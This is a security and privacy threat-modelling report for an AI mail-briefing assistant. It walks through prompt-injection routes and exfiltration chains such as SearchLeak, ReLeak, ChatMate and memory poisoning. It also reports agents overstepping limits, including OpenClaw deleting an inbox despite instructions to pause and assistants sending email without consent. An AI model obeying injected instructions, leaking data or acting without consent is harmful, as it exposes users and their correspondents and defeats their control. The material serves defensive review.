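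The connector may extract comments, speaker notes, hidden rows, white text and the words in images from a file. A reviewer needs the connector's actual output, because the document on screen may show less. Even a single spreadsheet cell can hold an attacker's instructions, as in an attack on a command-line assistant that Chang, Nikolić and colleagues discuss. The user asked about one customer, and the assistant's answer leaked data from other rows.

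The invitation study treats questions about recent documents as a rarer trigger for an attack than questions about mail or meetings. That holds for a chatbot that waits for questions, but the briefing assistant reads recently shared files every morning. The system can usually identify a file's owner but seldom the author of a particular paragraph, because a document with six editors normally reaches the model as one block of text.

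Chat differs from mail mainly in who can write. Colleagues post most messages, but many workspaces also admit guests from other companies, and automated services post alerts that may quote a customer's form or a public bug report. Messages appear in a shared channel without each member's approval, and a request such as "What did I miss?" may lead the assistant to read hundreds of them. The model may also receive display names, link previews and pasted text. The platform records which account posted a message, but not where any pasted text came from.

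### Web pages and links that prefill a prompt

The briefing assistant may gain access to the web so that it can open links in emails or look up a company before a meeting. The owner of a web page can write anything on it, and on many sites so can anyone who leaves a review or comment. The assistant reads this text when the user asks it to summarise the page. The system knows the page's address, but the address does not show which words came from the owner and which from a visitor.

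An attacker can also put instructions in a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Product teams add such links so that a button on a help page can start a conversation, but anyone can write one. The product presents the link's text to the model as the user's own request, and there may be no trace of where it came from. This is not strictly indirect prompt injection, because the model is not mistaking content for a command.

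In CoSnitch, one of the one-click Copilot flaws, the click opened the real Copilot site in the victim's logged-in session, according to Varonis. The page ran the attacker's prompt as soon as it loaded, bypassing the requirement that the user submit it. The prompt could then reach any service the victim had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. In a test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. Copilot finished the task even if the victim closed the tab straight after the page loaded.

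The system assumed that only the user would start a request to a connector, and the link made that assumption false. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 for the flaw.

Varonis found the automatic step by asking Copilot why such an attack could not work. Copilot's explanations revealed an undocumented setting in the link, which turned out to be active. A team should therefore list every way of starting a prompt, including undocumented ones, and test that those it believes are disabled really are.

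SearchLeak, which also needed one click, could expose emails, calendar events and files. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) dates the fix to early June 2026, before the disclosure on 15 June. Varonis advises users to read a prefilled prompt before it runs. That is sensible when the product waits for the user, but in CoSnitch users had no time to read the prompt.

### Stored memory

Many assistants keep a memory of facts and preferences that carries over from one session to the next. The assistant often writes the entries itself after reading mail, files or web pages, so anyone whose text it reads may be able to write to memory indirectly, even though it looks as if only the user can. Those entries can then reappear in later sessions, whatever the user asks about.

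In CoSnitch, an attack that researchers demonstrated on Copilot, an attacker's instruction on a web page entered the assistant's memory when the user asked for a summary. The summary looked normal, and the user did not notice the addition. Varonis reports that changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device would not remove the instruction. These are the usual steps after a break-in, but none of them clears the assistant's memory.

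Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describe a case in which Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised a document correctly, but the user's next reply led it to store a malicious instruction that affected later conversations. Embrace The Red combined long-term memory hijacking with data theft to create a persistent backdoor in the Copilot family.

Das and colleagues provide the most systematic measurements of delayed attacks. They built a simulated assistant that reads and sends mail and remembers earlier sessions. The assistant first reads one malicious email and stores an instruction from it. The instruction has no effect during the ordinary sessions that follow. Later, the user mentions something sensitive about their finances, health, legal affairs, taxes or identity. The attack succeeds if the assistant then emails all the personal details in the user's message to the attacker.

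The researchers compared four kinds of memory:

- An explicit list holds items the assistant has saved, and the user can inspect it.
- Mem0, a widely used memory system, has a model extract individual facts from conversations and update them.
- Searchable history stores pieces of past conversations and retrieves those that match the current message.
- Full history keeps past conversations in the model's context until it runs out of space.

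The researchers used an automated search to refine the malicious emails against each kind of memory, then tested the best ones on new cases. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal. These rates are for tests with no defence in place, where the sensitive message came after 100 harmless sessions. Each result for the two main models averages 60 runs. For GPT-5, the researchers reused the emails refined against the smaller GPT-5-mini.

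| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, reused emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable history | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Full history | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro did not steadily decline as the number of harmless sessions grew from 0 to 100. A test that ends with the session in which the assistant read the email would therefore miss the attack.

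The researchers assumed a well-prepared attacker who knew the assistant's standing instructions, memory system and tools, but not the model's internal parameters. They call the resulting figures an upper bound, but point out that an attacker could get close to it by building a copy of a public product. Individual figures also varied widely. When the researchers shuffled the order of the harmless sessions, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points for searchable history and 33 for full history. The large gap between having a memory and having none is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the four memory types.

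An attacker benefits when the assistant saves their text to memory, because this changes how the text reaches the model. Text from an email arrives as tool output, which some defences treat as untrusted. A stored memory is loaded alongside the product's standing instructions, which models tend to follow more readily than tool output. Unless the system recorded the memory's source, nothing shows that an outsider wrote it.

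The strictest of the four defences in the study keeps that record by labelling a session as tainted once the assistant has read mail or recalled a tainted memory, and then blocks sending. The attack success rate fell to 0% for every type of memory, but the assistant could no longer read an email and reply to it, which is one of the briefing assistant's main jobs. Storing only the user's own messages was less restrictive and cut the success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro to between 5% and 10% where the researchers could apply it, but the assistant then had trouble recalling its own earlier suggestions. Limiting each entry to 80 characters was the weakest defence, and left the rate for Gemini's explicit list at 85%.

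### Third-party connectors

Connecting an assistant to an outside service lets anyone who can write to that service write text for the assistant to read. If a team connects its customer-support system, for example, this includes every customer who can open a ticket. The user approves the connection once and does not approve each item that arrives afterwards.

*The Devil is in the Context* describes a case involving a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An outsider posted an issue, or problem report, in a public project. When the user asked the assistant to deal with it, the assistant collected information from the user's private projects and published it in the public one. The connector had access to both, and nothing inside the assistant maintained GitHub's separation between them.

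Add-ons can carry an attacker's instructions too. Some assistants let users install skills, which are packages of instructions for a particular kind of task. In another of the paper's cases, an attacker added text that people could not see to a copy of a genuine skill. The user had chosen to trust the skill, and the model received the hidden text along with the rest of it.

For each connector, the team should find out what the outside service records about authorship and whether the connector passes it on. Many services record who wrote a comment, but the assistant can't use this information if the connector returns only the text.

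### Internal content is not trusted content

Checking only external sources fails because the sender or storage location of a text does not identify who wrote it. If an employee forwards a supplier's email, pastes a web page into a planning document or copies a customer's complaint into chat, the text becomes internal without anyone having checked it.

The assistant can also copy a stranger's instructions into the user's files by itself. If it summarises a stranger's email and saves the summary there, the summary may repeat the instructions, and the file system will list the user as the summary's author. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues note that attackers can exploit this by getting their text into a source the system trusts, and that a stored memory has the same effect.

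Internal mail can carry an attacker's instructions if the attacker has taken over an employee's account or is an employee with a grudge. *Invitation Is All You Need!* includes bosses, colleagues and spouses among the attackers it considers, and such people may pass a filter that admits only known senders. Das and colleagues' benchmark delivers the attack through mail from an outsider, so its results do not cover attacks from a colleague's hijacked account.

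The internal label is still somewhat useful because writing to an internal source usually takes more effort than sending an email. It can justify lighter checks on a low-risk action such as listing a meeting. The assistant still shouldn't follow every instruction in an internal document, because writing one doesn't give even an honest colleague the authority to send the user's mail.

### The inventory for the briefing assistant

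The example product reads mail, calendars and shared files from the start. The other rows apply if the team adds those features.

| Data source | Who can write to it | Arrives without consent? | Fields that reach the model | Ordinary request that reads it | Origin still known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Anyone who has the address | Yes | Sender name, subject, body, quoted thread, extracted attachment text | Morning briefing, or a question about past mail | For the message, yes. For quoted or forwarded text, no |
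| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | Depends on the setting, but the invitation email arrives anyway | Title, time, attendees, description | Morning briefing, or "What's on today?" | The organiser, yes. For events the assistant created, the original author is lost |
| Shared files | Owners, editors, commenters, and outsiders who share a file | Often | File name, body, comments, hidden text, text in images if extracted | Morning briefing, or a request for a summary | The owner, yes. The author of a passage, seldom |
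| Chat | Colleagues, guests, automated services | Yes, in shared channels | Messages, display names, link previews, pasted text | "What did I miss?" | The poster, yes. The source of pasted text, no |
| Web pages | Site owners, and visitors who can post | No, someone or something must open the page | Page text, possibly including hidden text and code | "Summarise this page" | The address, yes. The author of a passage, seldom |
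| Links that prefill a prompt | Anyone who can get a link to the user | Needs one click | The whole prompt | Opening the link | No, the text appears to be the user's |
| Stored memory | The user, and indirectly anyone whose text the assistant reads | Yes, if the assistant saves entries by itself | Saved entries or pieces of past conversations | Potentially any later request | Only if the system saved it with the entry |
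| Third-party connectors | Anyone who can write to the connected service | Yes, after the user connects the account | Whatever the connector returns | Any request that uses the service | Only if the connector passes it on |

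## What can a hijacked assistant reach, do and leak?

Once a stranger's text has reached the model, the damage depends on what the assistant can read, what it can change and how information can leak. A review should assess these separately because different parts of the product determine them. The connectors' permissions determine what the assistant can read, and its tools determine what it can change. Information may leak through almost anything that handles the assistant's output, including services the team did not build.

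An assistant can leak mail even if it is blocked from sending any. *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, a SoylentNews repost of an Ars Technica report, describes how attackers got around a safeguard that stopped Copilot from sending emails and submitting web forms. They put the data into the formatting of Copilot's answers.

### Everything the user can read

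It makes sense to give the briefing assistant's connectors the user's own permissions, because the briefing should cover what the user is allowed to see and nothing else. With those permissions, however, an instruction in one email can start a search of the whole account. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the ReLeak attacker could obtain any emails, documents and financial information that the victim's Microsoft 365 permissions covered. Taler describes the same inherited access in SearchLeak, and lists earnings reports, salary information and acquisition plans among the files an attacker might reach.

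An assistant's permissions usually allow much more access than its task needs. A morning briefing needs about a day's mail, the day's events and a few recent files, but the mailbox permission may cover every message since the user joined the company, and the file permission every folder that colleagues have ever shared with them. A payroll folder that an employee could open poses little risk while the employee doesn't know it exists, but an assistant that searches every folder at once may find it on request. The Next Web points out that if organisations let Copilot index less content, any future flaw would expose less. For each connector, the review should therefore record both what the feature needs and what the permission allows, because an attacker who hijacks the assistant gets all the access the permission allows.

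New connectors widen the reach of old attacks. TechRadar reports that the CoSnitch attack could at first take only what the victim had told Copilot in chats. Connecting accounts exposed mail, files and calendar events to the same attack. A team that adds a connector has to reassess every injection vector already in its inventory, because each one now gives access to more data.

Some mail gives access to accounts that the assistant isn't connected to. Many services email a link for resetting a forgotten password, and some also email a one-time code as a second check at login. An attacker could ask a shopping site to reset the user's password, get the hijacked assistant to leak the emailed link, and use it to choose a new password. Taler therefore lists account takeover among SearchLeak's possible consequences.

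These codes and links expire, often after several minutes according to The Next Web, so an attacker has to use them quickly. In SearchLeak the theft began as soon as the victim clicked. An email waiting for the briefing assistant has no effect until the next briefing, when an old code would be useless. But an attacker can predict a briefing that runs at the same time every morning, so the reviewers shouldn't rely on codes having expired.

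The user's permissions limit what one attack can take. SearchLeak's published demonstration extracted the title of a single email, which can contain a security code but is far less than a company's files. How much more an attacker gets depends on what the model retrieves in one session and how much text the outbound channel can carry.

### Actions, from easiest to hardest to undo

*Invitation Is All You Need!* grades the operational harm of an attack by how hard it is to reverse. Harm is minor if the user can undo the action easily, moderate if undoing it takes some effort, and severe if it takes significant effort. Harm is critical if the user loses a capability altogether, for instance when someone takes over their account. Deleting a meeting counts as minor, since the user can reschedule it.

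Reversing an action does not always reverse its effects. The paper rates opening a window in the user's home as operationally minor, because the user can close it again. But it rates the same action as severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the user at home.

The user also has to notice an action before they can undo it. The paper assigns a small financial loss to switching on a boiler because a user who is away might not find out for hours or days. If the assistant deletes a meeting, the user may find out only from the people who attended.

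The table applies this to the actions a mail assistant might take, starting with the easiest to undo. The order is a judgement and may differ between products, for example if one keeps deleted files for longer.

| Action | What the user can undo | Who else it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | All of it, by deleting the draft before anyone sends it | Nobody until the user sends it |
| Add or delete a calendar event | The entry, but not a missed meeting | Other attendees, who may receive a cancellation |
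| Delete a message or file | All of it, while the service keeps deleted items | Colleagues who share the file |
| Operate a device | The command, but not what happened in the meantime | Anyone in the building |
| Share a file | Future access, but not copies that people have made | Co-authors, and anyone the file describes |
| Change a mail rule, such as automatic forwarding | The rule, but not the mail it has already forwarded | Everyone who wrote to the user while it was active |
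| Send a message | Usually nothing once it has left the organisation | Recipients, who have reason to trust the sender |

A forwarding rule needs special attention because it keeps working after the attack is over. A hijacked assistant only has to create the rule once, and the mail software will then forward the user's messages without the assistant's involvement. The briefing assistant has no reason to change forwarding rules, but the team should check that its mail permission doesn't include access to settings.

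Sending messages is the ability that harms other people most directly. A message from the user's real account looks genuine to the recipient and may pass filters that would block it if it came from a stranger. In the Enron mailbox experiment by Chang, Bao and colleagues, a hijacked assistant sent a phishing link to every one of the user's contacts. The recipients' own assistants may also read such a message. *Invitation Is All You Need!* cites an earlier research demonstration of a worm, Morris-II, that spread from one AI application to another. A reply sent by the briefing assistant can likewise become the untrusted email in someone else's morning briefing, under the name of a known contact.

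Read access alone can also harm people who have never used the assistant. A mailbox contains customers' complaints, job applications and colleagues' sick notes, and the people who wrote them had no say in whether an assistant would process them. If the team counts only harm to its own users, it will underrate a leak that harms these people but does the user little harm.

### ReLeak: three ways out of one assistant

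All three ReLeak attacks began with an email, but they differed in how the data left Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Copilot retrieved confidential information and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. As in EchoLeak, the browser loaded the image automatically and a permitted Microsoft service passed the data on. In this case the service was the Bing search engine. The data crossed the boundary between the display and the outside world.

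Copilot created a document containing a link with confidential information in it. Punto Informatico reports that the file was then saved to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services, where background processes fetched the link, even after the chat had ended. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The request that sent the data out came from Microsoft's own servers, so a check on what the browser loads could not have stopped it.

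The code route used Copilot's sandbox, which was meant to have no network access. The researchers got round the restrictions and had a Python program send the data straight to an outside server. The other two routes had not tested those network restrictions.

Each of the three routes worked on its own. Infosecurity Magazine adds that an attacker could have combined them, although the researchers did not demonstrate all three together. A team that fixed only the image route and retested with the same attack would have seen the attack fail and might have declared the problem solved.

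These routes would appear on a feature list as answers with pictures, document creation and data analysis. None is a communication feature, so a reviewer who asks which features communicate externally will probably miss all three. It is better to ask which features cause any machine to send a request to an address the model can influence. Embrace The Red describes another example from the Copilot family, in which data escaped through a feature for previewing HTML, the code that web pages are written in.

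### SearchLeak: two web flaws with a model between them

SearchLeak combined a link that prefilled a prompt with two kinds of flaw that web developers have known for more than a decade. The attack ran in this order:

1. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot's search feature treated the text in the link as instructions.
2. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote what it found into the address of an image in its answer.
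3. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as Copilot produced it, and requested the image as soon as it appeared.
4. Copilot finished, and only then did Microsoft's safeguard turn the formatting into harmless plain text. By that time the request had gone.
5. The request reached Bing, whose image search fetched the address it was given, which belonged to the attacker.

Steps 3 and 4 are a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The safeguard worked as designed, but it checked only the finished answer, and the browser did not wait for the answer to finish. Step 5 is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets someone else's server to request an address the outsider chose.

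Neither flaw would have given the attacker much without the model. Bing could be made to fetch an address, but an attacker who has to write the whole address in advance can include only what they already know. The rendering gap is harmless unless an attacker can get their own formatting into the answer. The model solved both problems by looking up something the attacker didn't know and writing it into an address the attacker had chosen. Taler says all three parts were necessary, so repairing any one would have broken this chain.

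Teams therefore need to reassess old, low-priority bugs in a review. A security team may have sensibly put off fixing a minor fault in an image service because an outsider could do little with it directly. That judgement no longer holds once a model with access to private mail can write the service's input.

### ChatMate: the layer beneath the sandbox

In ChatMate, a Word document with instructions hidden from the user led Copilot to run the attacker's code in its sandbox. Fiehler describes how the code then gained higher privileges inside the sandbox and used an unrelated flaw in the surrounding cloud infrastructure to break out to the internet-connected server underneath.

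HeadTopics identifies the flaw as a path traversal in the software that Microsoft's Azure cloud uses to run containers, which keep programs separate from one another. Path traversal lets a program reach files outside its assigned area. Ori Lahav, one of the researchers, said at the briefing that an AI sandbox is in principle the same as any older containment environment, and that this one exposed more to attack than necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) also describes the techniques as familiar, but with broader consequences because the assistant is connected to a company's sensitive data.

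In ReLeak, the code got past the sandbox's own network restrictions, whereas in ChatMate it left the sandbox and used the host machine's connection. So even if a sandbox has no internet access, the ChatMate route may still be open. Reviewers need to know what the sandbox runs on, what that machine can contact, and what separates the two.

ChatMate also gave the attacker a two-way connection, through which they could type new requests into the victim's live session and read the replies. An image request sends out only the data that the original instructions asked for, and the attacker needs another attack to follow up. In a ChatMate demonstration of about 35 seconds, the attacker asked for a transcript of every document that contained a password and a summary of private meetings. Because the attacker can read one answer before deciding what to ask for next, they can get much closer to everything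 the user's permissions allow.

### A catalogue of outbound channels

An outbound channel needs something to carry the data and something to deliver it. The table lists both because the team often controls only the carrier. A web address can carry a password or a few sentences, while a sent message or a program can carry whole documents.

| Channel | What carries the data | What delivers it to the outsider | Documented example |
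|---|---|---|---|
| Sent mail | The message or an attachment | The mail service | Tests on simulated assistants |
| Link in an answer | The link's address | The user's browser, after a click | Part of EchoLeak's background |
| Remote image | The image's address | The user's browser, sometimes through a permitted service | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak |
| Shared calendar entry | The event's description | The calendar service, which shows it to others | The flaw Miggo found in Gemini |
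| Shared file | The file itself | The file service, once the outsider has access | None among the cases here |
| Generated file | A link inside the file | The vendor's background services | ReLeak |
| Link preview | The link's address | A mail, chat or file service that fetches the page to describe it | Closely related to ReLeak's generated files |
| HTML preview | An address in the page's code | The preview feature | Embrace The Red |
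| Code execution | Anything the program can read | The sandbox, or the machine beneath it | ReLeak, ChatMate |
| Another app on the device | An address, or live video and sound | The browser or a video-call app | *Invitation Is All You Need!* |

The last row includes information that was never in the mailbox, such as the Zoom video in the invitation study. The researchers also treat opening a page in the phone's browser as a way of locating the user. Any website receives the network address of a device that contacts it, so even a request with no private text can reveal the user's rough location. When a service such as Bing makes the request instead, the outside server receives Bing's network address, not the user's.

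### The vendor's services belong on the diagram

The data-flow diagram for the briefing assistant ended at the app that displays the briefing. ReLeak shows that the diagram also has to include any services that may handle the output afterwards. A file store may index a document, a chat service may build a preview of a link, and a security scanner may open a link to check whether it is safe. Each of these services may contact an outside server while processing the model's output.

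To find them, the team can trace every kind of output the assistant produces (a briefing, a draft, a sent reply, a saved file) until nothing processes it further. At each service along the way, the reviewers ask whether it sends requests to addresses it finds in the content. If it does, the diagram needs an arrow from that service to the outside world, and the arrow crosses a trust boundary even though the service belongs to the same company. Taler recommends the same check for every entry on a list of permitted sites.

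The diagram should also show order and timing. SearchLeak's safeguard sat between the model and the user, so a diagram would have shown the answer passing through it. Showing the gap would have required a second arrow, from the unfinished answer straight to the browser. For generated files, the path to the outside may open only after the conversation has ended.

This is harder for a small company than for Microsoft. If the briefing assistant runs on top of somebody else's mail and file services, its developers can't inspect those services, and the provider may change them without notice. The developers can still observe how the services behave by placing a unique address, pointing to a server they own, in each kind of output and recording which machines request it over the following days. Any request they can't explain indicates an arrow missing from the data-flow diagram. A lack of requests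 is weaker evidence that the diagram is complete, since a service may fetch addresses only in certain file types or under certain settings.

### Counting the paths for the briefing assistant

Assume that the first release reads mail, calendar and shared files, drafts and sends replies, and displays a briefing that can include images and links. A stranger's email can then lead to an outside server in at least seven ways:

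1. The assistant sends a reply containing private data to an address the attacker controls.
2. The app loads an image in the briefing directly from the attacker's server.
3. The app loads an image from a permitted service, which passes the request on.
4. The user clicks a link in the briefing.
5. The user sends a draft without noticing what the assistant has put in it.
6. The user opens a draft, and the mail program loads a remote image in it.
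7. A background service fetches a link in a draft or a stored briefing, to preview, index or scan it.

The team has to check whether paths 6 and 7 exist, because that depends on the mail program and the services around it. Both paths should stay on the list until the team has checked.

The product manager may offer to remove sending from the first release and keep only drafts. That closes path 1 but leaves the other six open. Displaying the briefing as plain text, with no images or clickable links, would close paths 2, 3 and 4, but users would lose the links to their own documents. Neither change affects what the assistant puts in a draft.

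Planned features would add more paths for sending data out. Creating calendar events with outside guests, generating documents and opening web pages each add one. Running code adds two, one through the sandbox and one through the machine beneath it. That makes at least twelve paths in total. Most of the additions would reach the team as requests for convenience features, and their names wouldn't suggest that they could send data out.

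The first release has three data sources and seven ways out, which makes 21 combinations. The reviewers don't need to study each one, because all three sources feed the same model and text from any of them can lead it to try any way out. A control on one way out therefore covers mail, calendar and files together, while a filter on incoming mail covers only mail.

The number of paths doesn't measure risk, because one path that works every time is worse than six that seldom work. The count also misses some damaging leaks because the data never reaches an outside server. For example, if the assistant includes a salary spreadsheet in a reply to an all-staff mailing list, the data stays inside the company and follows none of the seven paths. The team should also count the paths by which data could reach a colleague who lacks permission to see it.

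## Which harms can occur without an attacker?

An assistant can expose confidential information even when everyone involved is honest and every permission check works. The cause is often a sharing setting that somebody chose years before the company bought the assistant.

### Oversharing

Oversharing means giving more people access to a file than its owner intended or their work requires. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a site that holds sensitive personnel documents and is open to "Everyone except external users". Employees might never have found the site on their own, but an assistant may show one of them a colleague's case in response to an innocent question about parental leave.

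Microsoft calls this the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. The company has an interest in saying so, since it sells clean-up tools and this account blames its customers' settings, but independent observers agree about the settings. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, writes that when Copilot was announced, permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and security relied on obscurity. More than 30 million people now have paid Copilot licences.

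It is unclear how often oversharing causes harm. Michael Bargury of Zenity, an AI security company, says he has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it, but he gives no number. The example that drew attention in 2026 comes from a comedy sketch in which an employee learns from Copilot that she is about to lose her job, as People Matters reports.

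Bargury points out that companies built their permission systems on the assumption that enough friction would deter curious people, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired". An assistant that removes this friction makes existing permission mistakes more harmful, so its threat model should cover them even though it didn't create them.

The remedies are slow or partial. Narrowing permissions disrupts people who rely on the broad access, and rules based on sensitivity labels miss unlabelled files. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a Microsoft control for such files, planned for January 2027, but the control works only if an earlier scan has classified them as sensitive. Bargury prefers to assume that agents will find sensitive data and to concentrate on detecting this quickly, but the employee has usually read the answer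 by then.

The briefing assistant makes oversharing worse in one respect, because it reports recently shared files without being asked. If a manager accidentally shares a restructuring plan with the whole company on Tuesday evening, the plan could appear in everyone's briefing on Wednesday.

### The Copilot fault with confidential mail

Even correctly labelled mail was exposed to Copilot in early 2026. Companies can set a Microsoft data-loss-prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing any email or document with a chosen label. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) shows such a policy working. The author sent a message labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

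On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential mail despite policies meant to prevent this. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items labelled confidential in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, at least 20 days after the fault began.

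Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible because the messages were in the user's own folders. Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept. The policy is meant to keep labelled content out of Copilot regardless of who asks, but it failed to do so in two folders. A summary may also lose the label, and the user can then paste it into a document for other people.

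A notice about the Copilot fault appeared on an NHS England support dashboard. The NHS said that the drafts and sent messages involved were visible only to their authors, and that no patient data had been exposed (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*). TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads, including incoming mail. Microsoft's statement mentions only messages the user wrote, but the presumption is reasonable because replies often quote the message they answer.

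Simulated attacks would probably have missed this fault because it involved no attack, but an ordinary test could have caught it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros observes that confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items. The team behind the briefing assistant should put a labelled message in every folder the assistant can read, ask the assistant about each message, and repeat the test with every release.

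### Mistakes with a real mailbox

In February 2026, an autonomous agent called OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. In this well-documented mistake, the agent ignored instructions to pause and ask for confirmation, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on. Goldman says she lost her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says she lost a large part of it.

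According to Fortune (2026), Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, with a prompt telling it to check with her. She believes her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which a system compresses earlier parts of a long session to make room in the model's context, and that her instruction was lost in the process. She said she had not worked out everything that happened. If she is right, a long enough task can remove a safety rule that exists only as text in the context. A pilot with fifty messages would not reveal this, so the team should also test on a mailbox as large as its heaviest user's.

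The evidence that assistants send email without consent is weaker. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Instinct, a personal assistant in private testing, sent an email for one user without prior consent. In September, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported a user's claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account, but the report relies on the user's word.

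An assistant can also disclose one correspondent's information to another, a mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice. Suppose a customer asks for a quote, and the assistant finds a similar thread and copies in the discount that the user agreed with a different customer. The user has permission to read both threads, the address is correct and the figure looks plausible, so the user may well approve the draft. If they do, the recipient learns a competitor's terms, and the user and the competitor may never find out.

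An assistant can send a message to the wrong person if the user has two contacts called Daniel, or reply to a whole thread when the user meant to reply to one person. It can also misread an ambiguous request such as "Clear my Friday", which could mean declining invitations or deleting events. How hard an action is to undo doesn't depend on whether an attack or a mistake caused it.

### What the product keeps

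Even a correct briefing can leave copies of people's mail in several places:

- **Prompts** record what the user asked, and a request to find the oncologist's email is revealing in itself.
- **Retrieved passages** may include whole threads, even if the briefing used one sentence.
- **Answers and drafts** include replies that the user decided not to send.
- **Logs** may contain all of the above, because developers need them to investigate faults.
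- **Memory** holds facts that the assistant extracted, often without a link to the original message.

Deleting an email from the mailbox removes none of these copies unless the team has built a way to delete them too. Disconnecting the mailbox may not remove them either, since it only stops the connector from fetching more. SC Media reports complaints that Instinct retained and summarised emails after users had revoked its access. A team can check for this by connecting a test mailbox, running a briefing, disconnecting the mailbox and then asking the assistant about the same messages.

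More people see the mail if employees or contractors read samples of conversations to judge quality or investigate abuse. Training a model on the mail creates a longer-lasting problem, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data and a company cannot easily remove one person's messages from a trained model. Instinct's terms give it a broad, perpetual licence to train on users' material, according to SC Media. The review should establish which of these uses are on by default and whether the company treats retrieved mail differently from what the user typed.

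### People who never agreed

Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) defines "you" as the user of the service. This definition is normal, but it leaves out the people who correspond with the user. A job applicant who emails a manager has not seen the privacy policy of the manager's assistant and has no account where they could change its settings.

Senders have never controlled what happens to their mail. Spam filters read it, search tools index it, and the recipient may show it to a secretary. An assistant that reads a message, summarises it and keeps nothing changes little for the sender. The change is much greater if the product stores the sender's words in its own logs, combines them with other sources or uses them for training, because senders would not expect this when they write an ordinary email.

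Companies can limit some of this processing. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a setting that keeps external mail out of the material Copilot uses to answer. The setting is off by default, only the recipient's administrators can switch it on, and senders cannot opt their messages out.

### LINDDUN and the data protection impact assessment

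LINDDUN is a privacy counterpart to STRIDE, developed by researchers at KU Leuven. Its name is a mnemonic for seven types of privacy threat, which a team looks for in the same data-flow diagram. The table gives one finding of each type for the briefing assistant.

| Privacy threat | Finding for the briefing assistant | Would a STRIDE review find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linking: connecting data about a person | The briefing puts a colleague's cancelled meetings next to an email about hospital visits | No, the user may read both |
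| Identifying: working out who someone is | The assistant matches an anonymous complaint to an earlier email | No, this breaks no access rule |
| Non-repudiation: leaving someone unable to deny an act | Logs keep a resignation letter that the user drafted and discarded | No, STRIDE favours keeping evidence |
| Detecting: learning that something exists | The assistant says it has found a file about redundancies but cannot show it | Possibly, as information disclosure |
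| Data disclosure: collecting, keeping or sharing too much | Logs hold whole threads | Partly, it would check who can open the logs but not whether they need the text |
| Unawareness and unintervenability: people do not know or cannot object | A customer has no idea that the assistant read their complaint | No |
| Non-compliance: breaking law or policy | The vendor keeps mail longer than it promised | Seldom |

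The "detecting" example resembles Copilot's reply about Project Bunny. The user in that case had written the message, so the reply revealed nothing new. The same reply would reveal the project's existence to a user who had not known about it, even though the policy was working as designed.

A data protection impact assessment covers similar risks and is sometimes required by law. Article 35 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires one before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. When a company buys the briefing assistant for its staff, the company is usually the controller, but the vendor is generally the controller for its own uses of the data, such as training. Under European regulators' 2017 guidance, an assessment is usually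 necessary when processing shows at least two of nine warning signs. The briefing assistant plausibly shows several, since it applies new technology to highly personal material and combines data from different sources.

The assessment must contain four things, which for this product would include:

1. A description of the processing and its purposes, with every copy of the mail and how long it lasts.
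2. A judgement of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. A briefing on one day's mail hardly justifies storing a searchable copy of ten years of it.
3. The risks to the people whose data it is, including correspondents as well as users.
4. The measures that will reduce those risks.

If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. Research on threats to people suggests why this is worth doing. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers in the field. These researchers treat participants as the experts on their own risks, whereas in STRIDE security engineers have that role. The interviews describe how the researchers work but do not measure whether they find more threats. Still, a union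 representative or a recent job applicant could probably name a harm the product team had missed.

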